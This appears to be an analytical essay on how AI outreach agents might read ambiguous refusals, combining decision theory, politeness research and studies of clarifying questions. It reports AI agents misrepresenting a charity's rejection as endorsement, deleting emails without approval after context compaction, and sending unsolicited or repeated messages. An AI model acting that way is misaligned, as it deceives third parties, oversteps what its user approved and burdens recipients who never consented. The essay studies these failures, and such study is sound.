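# Ambiguous refusals in AI-led outreach: what it costs to read them as soft or as firm

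## What makes a refusal ambiguous, and the two ways to misread it

When people write to strangers with a request, such as for an interview or a donation, many of the refusals they get do not make clear whether a second request would be welcome. AI systems now do some of this writing. An *outreach agent* is an AI system that contacts people on a user's behalf and handles their replies. The *user* is the person or organisation it acts for, and the *recipient* is the person it contacts, who has not hired the agent and owes it no reply.

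Suppose an agent is looking for speakers for a small conference. It invites a researcher, who answers, "Things are hectic this quarter, but thanks for thinking of me." She may mean that she is busy until the quarter ends and would consider an invitation after that. If the agent reads her reply this way, it sets a reminder and writes again in the first week of the next quarter. But she may be turning the conference down and using her schedule as a polite excuse. If the agent reads it that way, it crosses her off and moves to the next name. Her reply doesn't make clear which she means. "This quarter" suggests that the obstacle will pass, but she has not proposed a later date or shown any interest in the event, and people often end a correspondence with "thanks for thinking of me."

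The example is invented, but agents already do this kind of work. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes four AI agents that set out to gather 100 people for a story reading, spent weeks emailing venues, and ended up with 23 attendees at an event in San Francisco.

### Firm, soft and ambiguous

A *firm refusal* is a no that the recipient means to last, whatever its wording. A *soft refusal* is a no that depends on circumstances, after which the recipient would accept another contact. An *ambiguous refusal* is a reply whose wording fits both. The researcher may know which she meant even when her reply is ambiguous, and a colleague who knows that she never speaks at small events might see no ambiguity in it.

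She may also not have decided. Someone who has thought about an invitation for ten seconds probably has no settled view about next quarter. Survey researchers make a similar distinction between "hard" and "soft" refusals, and *Current Knowledge and Considerations Regarding Survey Refusals* (Dutwin, Loft and colleagues, 2014), a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, places the two on a continuum.

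Refusals also differ in scope. A person may firmly decline this year's conference but not mind being invited to the next one. Here is a rough sorting of six typical responses.

| Response | What it settles | What stays open | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please remove me" | No more messages from this sender | Nothing the agent needs to know | Firm |
| "Not interested" | This offer does not appeal | Whether a different offer would | Firm, at least for this offer |
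| "I'll pass" | No to this invitation | Whether a later one would be welcome | Ambiguous, nearer to firm |
| "Not right now" | No at present | Whether a later date is really open | Ambiguous, nearer to soft |
| "Maybe next year" | No for this year | Whether "maybe" means interest or courtesy | Ambiguous, nearer to soft |
| No reply | Nothing | Whether the message arrived, and what the person made of it | Not a refusal |

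The last column is based on wording alone, and practitioners would disagree about several rows. "Not interested" can be read either way. Dutwin and colleagues mention a lack of interest in the topic among the reasons that organisations often count as soft, but elsewhere they group "no interest" with the reasons that are unlikely to change. "Maybe next year" is also hard to classify because, according to the same report, people may refuse an interviewer by politely putting the interview off, and may even suggest a convenient later time. A named date is therefore some evidence of a soft refusal, but weaker evidence than it looks.

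Salesforce's *Be Ready for Your Prospect's Response*, a sales training unit, calls a maybe "almost worse than a flat out no", because the seller may spend time chasing someone who was never going to buy. It advises sellers to say they won't be offended by a no, and to ask whether anything will change later. As vendor material, the unit is evidence only of sales practice, but it does show that ambiguity is uncomfortable in ordinary selling because it can waste the seller's own time.

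### Why silence is not a refusal

An unanswered email does not belong in the same category as a vague no, because silence has too many possible causes. Cramton (2001) studied thirteen geographically dispersed teams of students who worked together largely by email, and found that silence had at various times meant that a teammate agreed, strongly disagreed, was indifferent, was away, had technical trouble, was busy with other work, was unsure how to raise a delicate matter, had not noticed a question, or did not realise that anyone wanted an answer. Teammates often guessed wrong. One student, Paul, thought he had sent six emails to his whole team, but because of an error in his mailing list, his teammate Don received none of them. Paul took Don's behaviour for resentment, and still did after finding the error.

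Cramton's cases involved teammates, who owed one another answers. Strangers have no such obligation, so their silence probably reflects a lack of interest more often. But we still can't tell from silence alone which of them are uninterested. Dutwin and colleagues report that the profession's standard definitions class unanswered mail and web invitations to named people as "unknown eligibility", not refusals, because researchers usually can't tell whether an invitation arrived. They add that where the email addresses are good, one may assume that a large portion of the unanswered invitations are implicit refusals.

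Silence is also the normal result of cold outreach. Salesforce tells trainees to expect no response to about 75% of even well-made emails. The Next Web's *AI is turning B2B outreach into a tragedy of the commons* reports that Belkins, an outreach company, counted replies to 0.45% of more than 7.5 million cold emails in 2025. Both numbers come from companies with something to sell, and they measure different things. At either rate, though, a sender who treated every silence as a refusal would be recording refusals from people who may never have seen the message.

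An AI agent may also have written to an address that does not exist. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. They had made up most of the addresses, and only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

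Silence is still not permission to keep writing, and each ignored message gives the sender less reason to send another. But someone who answers "I'll pass" has read the request and declined it, so another message would go against an answer they have already given.

### Two errors, and who pays for them

An agent can misread the researcher's refusal in two ways. In a *wrong stop*, it reads a soft refusal as firm and ends contact, though she would gladly have spoken in the spring if asked. In a *wrong follow-up*, it reads a firm refusal as soft and contacts her about the conference again.

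A wrong stop mainly harms the user, who loses a speaker. Sometimes it also harms the recipient, who wanted the slot and assumed the organisers would contact her again. The harm is limited, because the conference can usually find another speaker and the recipient can write to the organisers herself if she cares enough.

Following up on a refusal that was meant as final harms the recipient first, and she never asked to be contacted. The harm is greater than the minutes it takes to delete an email. On Christmas Day 2025, an AI Village agent sent an unsolicited thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Willison (2025) recounts in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* that Pike wrote publicly that he could not remember when he had last been so angry. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, responded that the time wasted was probably minimal,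 but that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. This was a friendly first message to someone who had not refused anything, and it is hard to believe that a second message after a refusal would be received better.

The sender's reputation can also suffer. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that readers treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character, apparently because an unaided message takes more effort and is harder to fake. An agent's considerate phrasing ("no pressure at all, just checking in") may therefore earn the user less goodwill than the same words from a busy organiser. People may also blame the wrong party. Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, whose model's name was on the Pike email, although Anthropic had no part in the experiment. The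 sender may also face legal claims, depending on the channel and on what the recipient asked for.

The last group affected is other senders, whose messages people trust less. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in around $200 million worldwide, or about one dollar of revenue for every $100 of cost. Bulk spam is much cruder than a second note to a conference speaker, but the example shows how far losses to others can exceed the sender's gains when the sender does not pay for the recipient's attention. The evidence on present-day outreach is thinner. In the Belkins data, the average reply rate fell from 0.50% in the first half of 2025 to 0.40% in the second, but The Next Web says this does not prove AI was the cause.

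Job applications are a better-documented case. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from Freelancer.com, where coders bid for small jobs with a short written proposal. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less (bids ran from $30 to $250). Afterwards, the advantage from tailoring fell sharply. They then simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing from written proposals. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. An organiser who spends half an hour on a personal invitation is in much the same position as those able workers if recipients can no longer tell her letter from an agent's.

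The two errors also differ in what the user sees. When the agent wrongly stops, no one writes in to say that a second invitation would have been welcome. When it wrongly follows up, the recipient occasionally sends an angry reply but more often probably just deletes the message. A correct follow-up produces a speaker, so a user who judges the agent by the speakers it books will see the benefits of persistence and very little of the harm it does.

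### What changes when an AI system does the writing

Human organisers misread refusals as well, but they have to write the next message themselves, and most will not write a second invitation unless they think it has some chance. Language models remove that effort. Galdin and Silbert describe them as producing polished text in seconds "at virtually no cost", and the blogger behind *AI Weirdness* received six emails from one AI agent within a minute. The problem reached users too in early 2026, when an agent sent its owner and his wife more than 500 messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The sales trainer's objection that a maybe wastes the seller's time no longer applies either. If the agent considers only the burden on its user, one more message will nearly always seem worth sending.

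When ten human organisers read "things are hectic" in slightly different ways, their mistakes partly offset one another. That doesn't happen when one AI agent reads every reply the same way. Suppose the agent treats that sentence as a soft refusal, but a third of the people who write it mean a firm no (a made-up figure). Then 3,000 such replies lead to 1,000 wrong follow-ups, with no cautious colleague to hold some of them back.

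Using a different model for each campaign might not help much if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether different models agree more with one another than with the truth. It also describes the fear of "systemic exclusion", in which one person is rejected everywhere because every employer uses the same algorithm. In outreach, every agent could read someone's usual way of putting things off as firm and stop inviting them, or read it as soft and keep inviting them indefinitely. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that a single algorithm raises the risk of such exclusion in fields like hiring and lending. Uniformity also has one clear advantage, since one correction reaches every conversation. After the Pike email, the AI Village team told its agents to stop sending unsolicited mail, and Binksmith reported early on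 that they had changed their approach completely.

An agent can also lose an instruction from its memory. When its working record grows longer than its model can process at once, the software replaces the record with a summary, a step called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Across their wider tests, the summarising methods kept only 17% of such standing instructions on average.

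Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found a related asymmetry without any compaction. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation and 33% at the sixteenth, but kept meeting positive requirements every time. In outreach, "Do not write to this researcher again" would be a prohibition and "Find eight speakers" a requirement.

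Both experiments tested instructions from the people in charge of the agent, so they apply to recipients' refusals only by analogy. But a refusal is one line in one email among hundreds, and there is no obvious reason it would survive better. Wang and colleagues got retention above 90% by storing the instructions separately from the summary. A *do-not-contact list*, a lasting record of people the sender must not approach again, does roughly the same thing.

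Agents can misrepresent even a clear refusal, and having a record of it doesn't always prevent this. In Tekofsky's account, the charity Heifer International sent each of two AI Village agents an explicit rejection. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach" and told the other agents that this amounted to "social proof". The other, Claude Opus 4.1, had understood its own rejection and had a note of it in memory, alongside Sonnet's claim. It still told other organisations that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

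### Three default rules

A *default rule* is what the sender does with an unclear refusal when nothing else settles how to read it. *One polite follow-up* means the agent invites the researcher once more after the quarter ends and stops for good if she doesn't accept. *One direct question* means the agent sends her a *clarifying question*, a single message that asks only whether she wants to hear from the sender again, and follows her answer. *A final no* means the agent treats her reply as a firm refusal, puts her on the do-not-contact list and leaves it to her to make any further contact.

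## Decision theory: when to follow up, ask or stop

The best of these rules depends on how likely the refusal is to be soft and how bad each mistake would be. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives a simple way to combine the two. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, and a real campaign would need its own.

### The threshold for a second message

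Let *p* be the probability that the researcher's "hectic this quarter" was a soft refusal. Let *B* be the value lost by a wrong stop and *H* the cost of a wrong follow-up. An agent that stops makes a mistake only if the refusal was soft, so its average loss is *p* × *B*. An agent that follows up makes a mistake only if the refusal was firm, so its average loss is (1 − *p*) × *H*. Following up is better when (1 − *p*) × *H* is smaller than *p* × *B*, which rearranges to:

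*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If losing the speaker does 50 units of harm and an unwelcome second invitation does 200, the threshold is 200/250, or 0.8, so the agent should write again only if it is more than 80% sure that the refusal was soft. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. Equal harms give a threshold of 0.5. Someone who thinks 200 is far too high for one polite email, and puts it at 25, gets a threshold of one third.

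Now suppose that only 10 of the 200 falls on the sender, as lost goodwill and the odd complaint. The rest falls on the researcher and on other people who write to her. A sender that counts only its own 10 gets a threshold of 10/60, or about 0.17. If everyone agrees that the refusal is as likely to be soft as firm, this sender will write again, while someone who counts all the harm will stop. They will disagree in the same way about every reply with a *p* between 0.17 and 0.8. Better evidence about what people mean by "hectic" wouldn't settle this, because they agree about *p* and disagree about whose harm to count.

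Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to an agent that orders supplies for a company. The order affects vendors, rivals and workers, none of whom took part in the decision to delegate it. The usual remedies are liability after the harm and regulation before it. In outreach, either would work by raising the sender's *H* from 10 towards 200. But liability depends on tracing the harm to someone, which is hard when a web page, a model and a set of permissions jointly caused it. The commenters who blamed Anthropic for the Rob Pike email had this problem.

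Some people would object to weighing harm against benefit. The researcher never agreed to trade her peace and quiet against a stranger's need for a speaker, so perhaps harm to her should count for more. Doubling the weight on *H*, for example, raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.89. The formula can't, however, represent the view that a refusal rules out further contact whatever the benefit. People who hold that view don't need *B*, but they still have to judge whether a vague reply was a refusal of further contact.

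### Adding a question

A clarifying question should bother a firm refuser less than a second invitation does, because it is short and offers an easy way out. Call its cost to a firm refuser *h*. Its drawback is that some soft refusers won't answer, and the agent loses them. Let *r* be the probability that a soft refuser answers yes, and assume that the agent stops if the answer is no or never comes. Compared with stopping, asking gains *r* × *B* when the refusal was soft and loses *h* when it was firm. Asking therefore beats stopping when:

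*p* > *h* / (*rB* + *h*)

Following up directly avoids losing the soft refusers who would ignore a question, but it costs each firm refuser *H* instead of *h*. It beats asking when:

*p* > (*H* − *h*) / ((1 − *r*)*B* + *H* − *h*)

If *B* stays at 50 and *H* at 200, and *r* is 0.6 and *h* is 20, the formulas imply that the agent should stop below 0.4, ask between 0.4 and 0.9, and follow up above 0.9. The table shows the average gain or loss compared with stopping.

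| Probability that the refusal is soft | Ask | Follow up | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −5 | −125 | Stop |
| 0.50 | +5 | −75 | Ask |
| 0.85 | +22.5 | +12.5 | Ask |
| 0.95 | +27.5 | +37.5 | Follow up |

At 0.85 the agent would do better to follow up than to stop, but it does better still by asking.

Horvitz worked out this reasoning before language models existed, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He applied it to LookOut, a program that read incoming email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule meetings. He compared four outcomes, according to whether the user wanted help and whether the program acted, and found the probability of the user wanting help at which acting and waiting were equally good. Adding the option to ask gave him two thresholds. LookOut waited below the lower one, asked between the two and acted above the higher one. Users could set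 the thresholds. If a user ignored its question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz didn't have to decide whose interests to count, because the person LookOut interrupted was also the person it was meant to help.

The middle zone, the range of *p* where asking is the best choice, exists only if *h* is less than *r* × *H*. In the example *h* is 20, well under the limit of 120. If only one soft refuser in ten would say yes, the limit falls to 20 and asking is never the best choice. The zone also disappears if firm refusers find the question nearly as annoying as another invitation, which they might if they have met it before as a sales technique. The case for asking therefore depends on whether people answer such questions and how much the questions bother them. Field experiments on reminders give evidence about the size of *h* and *H*.

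### Research on agents that ask

Several research groups have recently built this sort of calculation into language-model agents, though for a different situation. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works for a user whose request is vague. The agent estimates what the user might want, considers the possible answers to a question, and works out how much better its final choice would be on average if it had the answer. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In our example with *p* at 0.5, stopping now yields 0 and asking has an expected gain of 15, which exceeds the expected annoyance of 10, so the agent asks. Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

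Asking is most valuable at the threshold between stopping and following up, where the expected loss from a wrong guess is greatest, which is not always where the agent is most uncertain. If asking carried no penalty and everyone answered truthfully, a question would be worth 25 at a *p* of 0.5, because without it the agent would stop and lose 50 half the time. At 0.8 it would be worth 40, although the agent is less uncertain. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this case against methods that ask whichever question reduces uncertainty most. On a set of household cooking tasks, its agent satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences, against 44% for a model trained specially to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions.

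Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, asked for fewer clarifications at higher reasoning effort. The models seem to have spent the extra effort on composing a better answer. An outreach agent with the same habit would think hard about what "hectic" meant and settle on an interpretation without checking it with the researcher.

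People seem to ask for clarification roughly as the theory recommends. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 120 participants imagine instructions from someone they knew, such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated a clarifying question about 20 points more likely when there were two options instead of one, and a third option made no clear difference. They also rated it more likely when a mistake would be more serious, as when the task was to break down a door with a sledgehammer, but only by about 4 points. An agent modelled on human judgement may therefore respond more to the presence of doubt than to the stakes.

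Agents can also ask too many questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service agents a fixed number of questions per task. Without a limit, the agents averaged 2.84 questions. Limits of one to three reduced the demand on users' attention by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of their task score. The measure of demand gives extra weight to questions that are hard to read, or whose answers the agent already has or could look up. Asking someone who wrote "please remove me" whether she would like more messages would be a clear example. The eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra, differed widely in how much they gained per unit of user attention. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests coding and database agents on tasks with missing information and penalises needless questions, reports that training can improve agents' judgement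 about when to ask.

In all of this work the agent asks its own user, who wants the task done and has some reason to answer. Language models played the users in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, so the reply rates are weak evidence of how busy people would respond, let alone strangers. The methods apply most directly to questions an outreach agent could put to the organiser. He may know that the researcher never speaks at small events, and he can say how badly he needs her. Asking him doesn't burden her, but he doesn't know what she meant by her reply unless she has told him.

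### When the question gets no answer

Suppose the agent starts with *p* at 0.5 and asks, and 60% of soft refusers and 20% of firm refusers answer. Out of 100 people, 50 of each type, 20 soft refusers and 40 firm refusers don't reply. The probability that a silent person is a soft refuser is therefore 20/60, or about 0.33. That is below 0.4, so the agent stops.

The result depends on firm refusers being less likely to reply than soft refusers. They might not be, because someone who badly wants the messages to end has a good reason to write "no". If 80% of firm refusers answered, silence would instead raise the probability of a soft refusal to 0.67. If the agent writes "If I don't hear from you, I won't write again", a firm refuser can end the messages by doing nothing, while a soft refuser has to reply to keep the offer open. Silence then becomes better evidence of a firm no, provided the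 agent keeps its promise.

Applying the formula with the same *r* and *h* each time can also make the agent ask too often. From a starting *p* of 0.8, silence lowers *p* to 0.67, which is still high enough to justify asking again. A second silence lowers it to 0.5 and a third to 0.33, so the agent would send three questions before giving up. But someone who has ignored one question is less likely to answer the next and more likely to resent it. If *r* falls to 0.3 and *h* rises to 60 for the second question, asking again makes sense only when *p* is above 0.8, so the agent stops after the first. This is a reason to define a clarifying question as a single message that is not repeated if it goes unanswered.

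### Reasons to weight a wrong follow-up more heavily

Setting *H* at four times *B* assumes that one error is much worse than the other. People defend this assumption with several arguments, some better than others.

One argument for stopping is that the researcher can still write to the organiser afterwards, but nobody can take back an email she has already read. In the model, this means that some soft refusers recover the opportunity themselves, which shrinks *B*. If a fifth of them do, *B* falls from 50 to 40 and the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.83. Even if half do, it rises only to 0.89. Reversibility therefore raises the threshold, but not by much on its own. An irreversible harm can also be very small, like the ten seconds it takes to delete a message.

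Reversibility alone can even favor following up. The agent in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asks fewer questions when its user can easily correct it afterwards, since acting and being corrected is often as quick as asking. In outreach, a wrong follow-up is easy to notice, and the researcher can correct it by writing "I did say no," but she can't notice a wrong stop because nothing arrives. However, the correction falls to her, and having to refuse twice is much of the harm. Senders can make a wrong stop easier to reverse with almost no burden on anyone, for instance by saying in the original invitation how to get in touch later.

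Rare but severe harms make a larger difference. Suppose a typical wrong follow-up does 20 units of harm, but one in a thousand does 100,000 because it frightens someone with a history of being harassed, or sets off a public row or a lawsuit. The rare cases add 100 to the average, which raises *H* to about 120 and the threshold from 0.29 to 0.71. *H* should also include any damages the law sets per message. An agent that sends 10,000 wrong follow-ups a year would expect ten of these severe cases annually, while a human organiser who sends 20 would expect one in fifty years and could easily never learn that the risk exists.

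This argument's weakness is that its answer depends almost entirely on two numbers that nobody knows well. If the disaster were ten times rarer, it would add only 10 to *H*. Rare large benefits, such as an invitation that leads to a career, should also be added to *B* for consistency. Still, senders have some idea of the best that can come of a booking but usually know nothing about a stranger's history, which favours caution.

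The number of senders also matters. If thirty organisations each get a vague no from the same researcher and each allows itself one polite follow-up, she receives thirty more messages, even though each organisation has acted reasonably by its own standards. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes a similar pattern in courts, where some litigants file many meritless claims that are individually permitted but together overwhelm the court. The paper collects 84 recent surges in requests to public bodies that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI use, although its method can't show that AI caused them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) leaves open whether agents searching on people's behalf could create enough congestion to erase the gains from easier search. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites theoretical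 work by Arnosti and colleagues (2021) in which too many applications destroy value on matching platforms and limiting applications restores it.

This is a good argument against mass outreach, but a weaker one against following up on ambiguous refusals. At the 0.45% reply rate Belkins found, a thousand cold emails bring four or five replies. Even if every one were an ambiguous refusal, a single follow-up to each would add less than half a percent to the traffic. Nearly all of the traffic is first messages and reminders to people who never answered. The argument is stronger for personal invitations, which many people answer, and for recipients in such demand that they turn down requests every day.

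Senders see bookings more easily than annoyance. This bias in the feedback is probably the strongest argument for caution with AI agents in particular, because it affects how they would learn *p* and *H*. Take 100 follow-ups to ambiguous refusals, half of them soft. Among the 50 soft refusers, 20 accept and the others don't reply. Among the 50 firm refusers, two complain and 48 delete the message. If the agent estimates *p* from the people who answered, it gets 20/22, or 0.91, which is just over the threshold for following up without asking, although the true figure is 0.5. If it measures harm by complaints, it finds only two of the 50 wrong follow-ups, or 4%.

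Training could make this worse. The *HiL-Bench* result suggests that developers can use rewards to train an agent's judgement about when to ask. If the reward counted booked speakers but not deleted emails, the same technique would teach an outreach agent to persist. A sender therefore needs an estimate of *p* that doesn't come from its own log of replies. One possible source is the conversion rates that survey researchers record when they go back to people who declined.

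### What caution costs

Many people who want an offer won't come back for it, so a cautious default can leave them without it. The researcher may have meant to reply in the spring and lost the email among two hundred others. If *H* includes the burden on a recipient, *B* must also include the benefits she would miss without a follow-up.

Caution also hurts some users far more than others. One wrong stop barely affects a company with a thousand prospects, but a job seeker with five leads loses a fifth of her chances. With her *B* at 400 and the other numbers unchanged, she should follow up whenever *p* is above one third if her only other option is to stop. If she can also ask, asking is best when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.53. Her agent should therefore ask at even odds and stop only when the refusal is almost certainly firm. A fixed rule of treating every unclear answer as final would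 serve her badly.

Schmitz and colleagues find that fees and other friction are the fastest way for government services to hold back a surge of requests, but often make services less accessible and can treat people unequally. The parallel with outreach is partial, but a strict no-second-message rule is also friction, and a user with an assistant, a network and a famous name can get around it more easily than one who has only the agent.

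But every user would like to be treated as the job seeker. The sender sets *B* and nobody checks it, so a sales team can always describe a prospect as vital. A recipient can't tell from the message how much the sender really has at stake, and an unwanted second email bothers her just as much when the sender is desperate. Asking is much less sensitive to exaggeration than following up. If a company falsely claims a *B* of 400, a researcher with a 50% chance of having refused firmly still gets a short question instead of another pitch.

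### Whose costs bias the reading

So far the agent has formed an unbiased estimate of *p* and then applied a threshold. *Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000), which sets out a well-known theory in psychology, suggests that human minds may instead build a bias into the estimate itself. It starts from the observation that the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Engineers make fire alarms oversensitive because a missed fire is worse than a false alarm, so the alarms make more errors overall but less harmful ones. Haselton and Buss argue that natural selection biased human judgement in a similar way wherever one error was consistently more harmful over evolutionary history.

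Their main example, how men read women's interest in them, is close to our subject. They argue that an ancestral man who wrongly saw sexual interest lost only some time and effort, whereas one who missed it lost a chance to reproduce, so men should tend to overestimate women's interest. In their study, 289 students rated how likely various behaviours were to signal sexual interest, on a scale from −3 to +3. Men's ratings of women averaged 0.12, while women's ratings averaged −0.34 for other women and −1.69 for themselves.

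That explanation considers only how each error harms the man, not how an unwanted advance harms the woman, unless she is his sister. Haselton and Buss predicted that the bias would shrink when men judged their sisters, whose interests they partly share, and it did: on the matching questions, men's ratings averaged −1.03 for sisters and 0.02 for other women. If the theory is right, a difference in harm between the two errors favours a biased reading that benefits the person doing the reading. The theory would also explain why an outreach agent tuned to its user's results leaned towards reading refusals as soft, but it wouldn't give the recipient any reason to accept that bias.

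The evidence for the evolutionary account is indirect, because it comes from questionnaires filled in by undergraduates and nobody can observe the ancestral costs. A rival account, the default-model hypothesis, is that people use their own desires as a guide to other people's. *Misperception of Romantic and Sexual Interests* tested both accounts and found in two studies that a person's own interest strongly predicted misreading the other person's. Both accounts raise much the same worry for outreach, that a sender who badly wants a yes is the most likely to read one into "thanks for thinking of me."

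McKay and Efferson distinguish between acting to avoid the more harmful error and holding skewed beliefs. The first is ordinary decision theory and requires no false beliefs. The novel claim in error management theory is that the beliefs themselves are skewed, which they point out requires some limit on the mind's ability to hold accurate ones. A designer has no reason to build such a limit into an agent. If the unbiased estimate for a reply is 0.6, the agent in our main example should ask. If it has been trained to be "careful" by reading unclear replies as firm, it may report 0.3 and stop, because the harm of intrusion has been counted once in the estimate and again in the threshold. An organiser checking the log could not tell how much of the 0.3 came from the researcher's words.

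## How people word refusals, and how well people and language models read them

The organiser usually has to estimate *p* from the researcher's words alone. These are limited evidence, because people who mean a firm no tend to write much the same things as people who are simply busy.

### Why people word a firm no softly

The best-known explanation is politeness theory, which Brown and Levinson (1987) set out in *Politeness*. They built it on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the image of oneself that one wants others to respect. *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts* (Koutlaki, 2002) summarises the two kinds of face that everyone has. Negative face is the wish to act and direct one's attention without interference, and positive face is the wish for others to approve of what one wants. An invitation to speak threatens the researcher's negative face because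 she now has to accept a commitment or decline it. Her refusal threatens the organiser's positive face because it may imply that his conference isn't worth her time.

People can limit the damage of a refusal by hinting. A teaching page from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) explains that politeness theory calls this going "off the record", which means doing something socially threatening so indirectly that the speaker could plausibly deny having done it. If someone says "Things are hectic this quarter" and the organiser takes offence, she can say she only meant that she was busy. Because the vagueness is useful to her, even a more skilled reader can't always tell what she meant.

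Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, have found that people usually accept an invitation at once and in plain words (reviewed in Kitzinger and Frith, 1999, *Just say no?*). When they refuse, they tend to pause, start with something like "well", add thanks or a compliment, and give a reason. In one recording, a woman invited to dinner on Saturday waits 0.4 seconds and then refuses without saying no: "Well it'd be great but we promised Carol already." People who refuse typically say they can't come, which avoids saying that they don't want to. A bare, immediate "no" often sounds rude or hostile. A researcher with no interest in the conference therefore has as much reason to mention her schedule as one who would love to speak there.

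Email also removes one of the better clues to a refusal, the pause before the answer. Kitzinger and Frith report that in conversation, a gap of about two-tenths of a second is enough to make people expect a refusal. A two-day gap before an email reply could mean reluctance, a full inbox or a weekend.

### One email, piece by piece

Linguists most often sort refusals with a list that Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz drew up in 1990. They asked Japanese and American speakers of English to complete short written dialogues in which someone turns down a request, invitation, offer or suggestion. Direct refusals include "no" and "I can't", and indirect ones include regret, excuses, alternatives and promises. Thanks and compliments count only as "adjuncts", which accompany a refusal without being one. *Refusals*, a teaching page from CARLA, a language centre at the University of Minnesota, reproduces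 the list and adds that a refusal often has a lead-in, a main refusal and follow-up remarks.

Suppose the researcher had sent a fuller reply: "Thank you so much for the invitation. It sounds like a wonderful event. I'm afraid things are hectic this quarter, so I don't think I can take this on. Maybe next year!"

| Her words | Formula | What they suggest about a later invitation |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you so much for the invitation" | Gratitude (adjunct) | Almost nothing, since most polite refusals include it |
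| "It sounds like a wonderful event" | Positive opinion (adjunct) | Very little, unless she mentions something specific |
| "I'm afraid" | Regret | Very little |
| "things are hectic this quarter" | Excuse | A temporary obstacle, if the excuse is true |
| "I don't think I can take this on" | Inability, softened | Nothing, but it does settle this year's event |
| "Maybe next year!" | Promise of future acceptance, hedged | Some openness, or a kind way to finish |

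The fifth piece is the only direct refusal, and it concerns this year. Someone refusing firmly could also write everything that might bear on next year. Even "maybe next year" resembles "I'll do it next time", which the list gives as an ordinary way to refuse. The list also includes "I'll think about it", which it classes as avoidance.

Postponements aren't all alike, though. In *Refusals in Early Modern English drama texts*, Reichl (2018) revised the list after reading ten comedies from 1560–1599 and 1720–1760, taking into account the attitude each refusal expresses. One character answers, "Any time but now," and proposes the next day at the other man's chambers. Reichl counts this as a positive attitude to the request, because the speaker is willing to grant it in a slightly different form. Deflections express no attitude. By this standard, "Could you ask me again in January? I'd like to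 present the new survey" is more encouraging than "maybe next year", though it still doesn't prove willingness.

The strength of such evidence depends on how much more often soft refusers use a phrase than firm refusers do. Suppose 60% of soft refusers and 30% of firm refusers add "maybe next year" (both figures are invented). If the agent started at even odds, the phrase raises *p* to 60/90, or 0.67. The agent should still ask, because in the main example from the last section it should ask whenever *p* is between 0.4 and 0.9. Wording alone would raise *p* from even odds to 0.9 only if soft refusers used the phrase nine times as often as firm refusers. A thank-you or a mention of a busy calendar won't be close to that ratio, but a request to write again about a particular talk might be.

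Much weaker evidence is enough to justify stopping. On the same invented figures, 40% of soft refusers and 70% of firm refusers don't mention next year. A reply that doesn't mention it therefore lowers *p* to 40/110, or 0.36, and the agent should stop. An agent that looks only for encouraging phrases will miss this evidence.

### Whether people recognise an indirect no

Kitzinger and Frith asked whether a woman has to say "no" for others to understand that she is refusing sex. They held focus groups with 58 female school and university students about how they refuse and why a plain no is hard to say. The women described, in their own terms, much the same pattern that conversation analysts had found. They thought a blunt no would seem arrogant or make them feel foolish. They recommended softening the refusal, and they preferred to say they were unable, for example because of illness, even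 when this was untrue. Many suggested some version of "not yet", and one said she would answer, "look, maybe sometime in the future."

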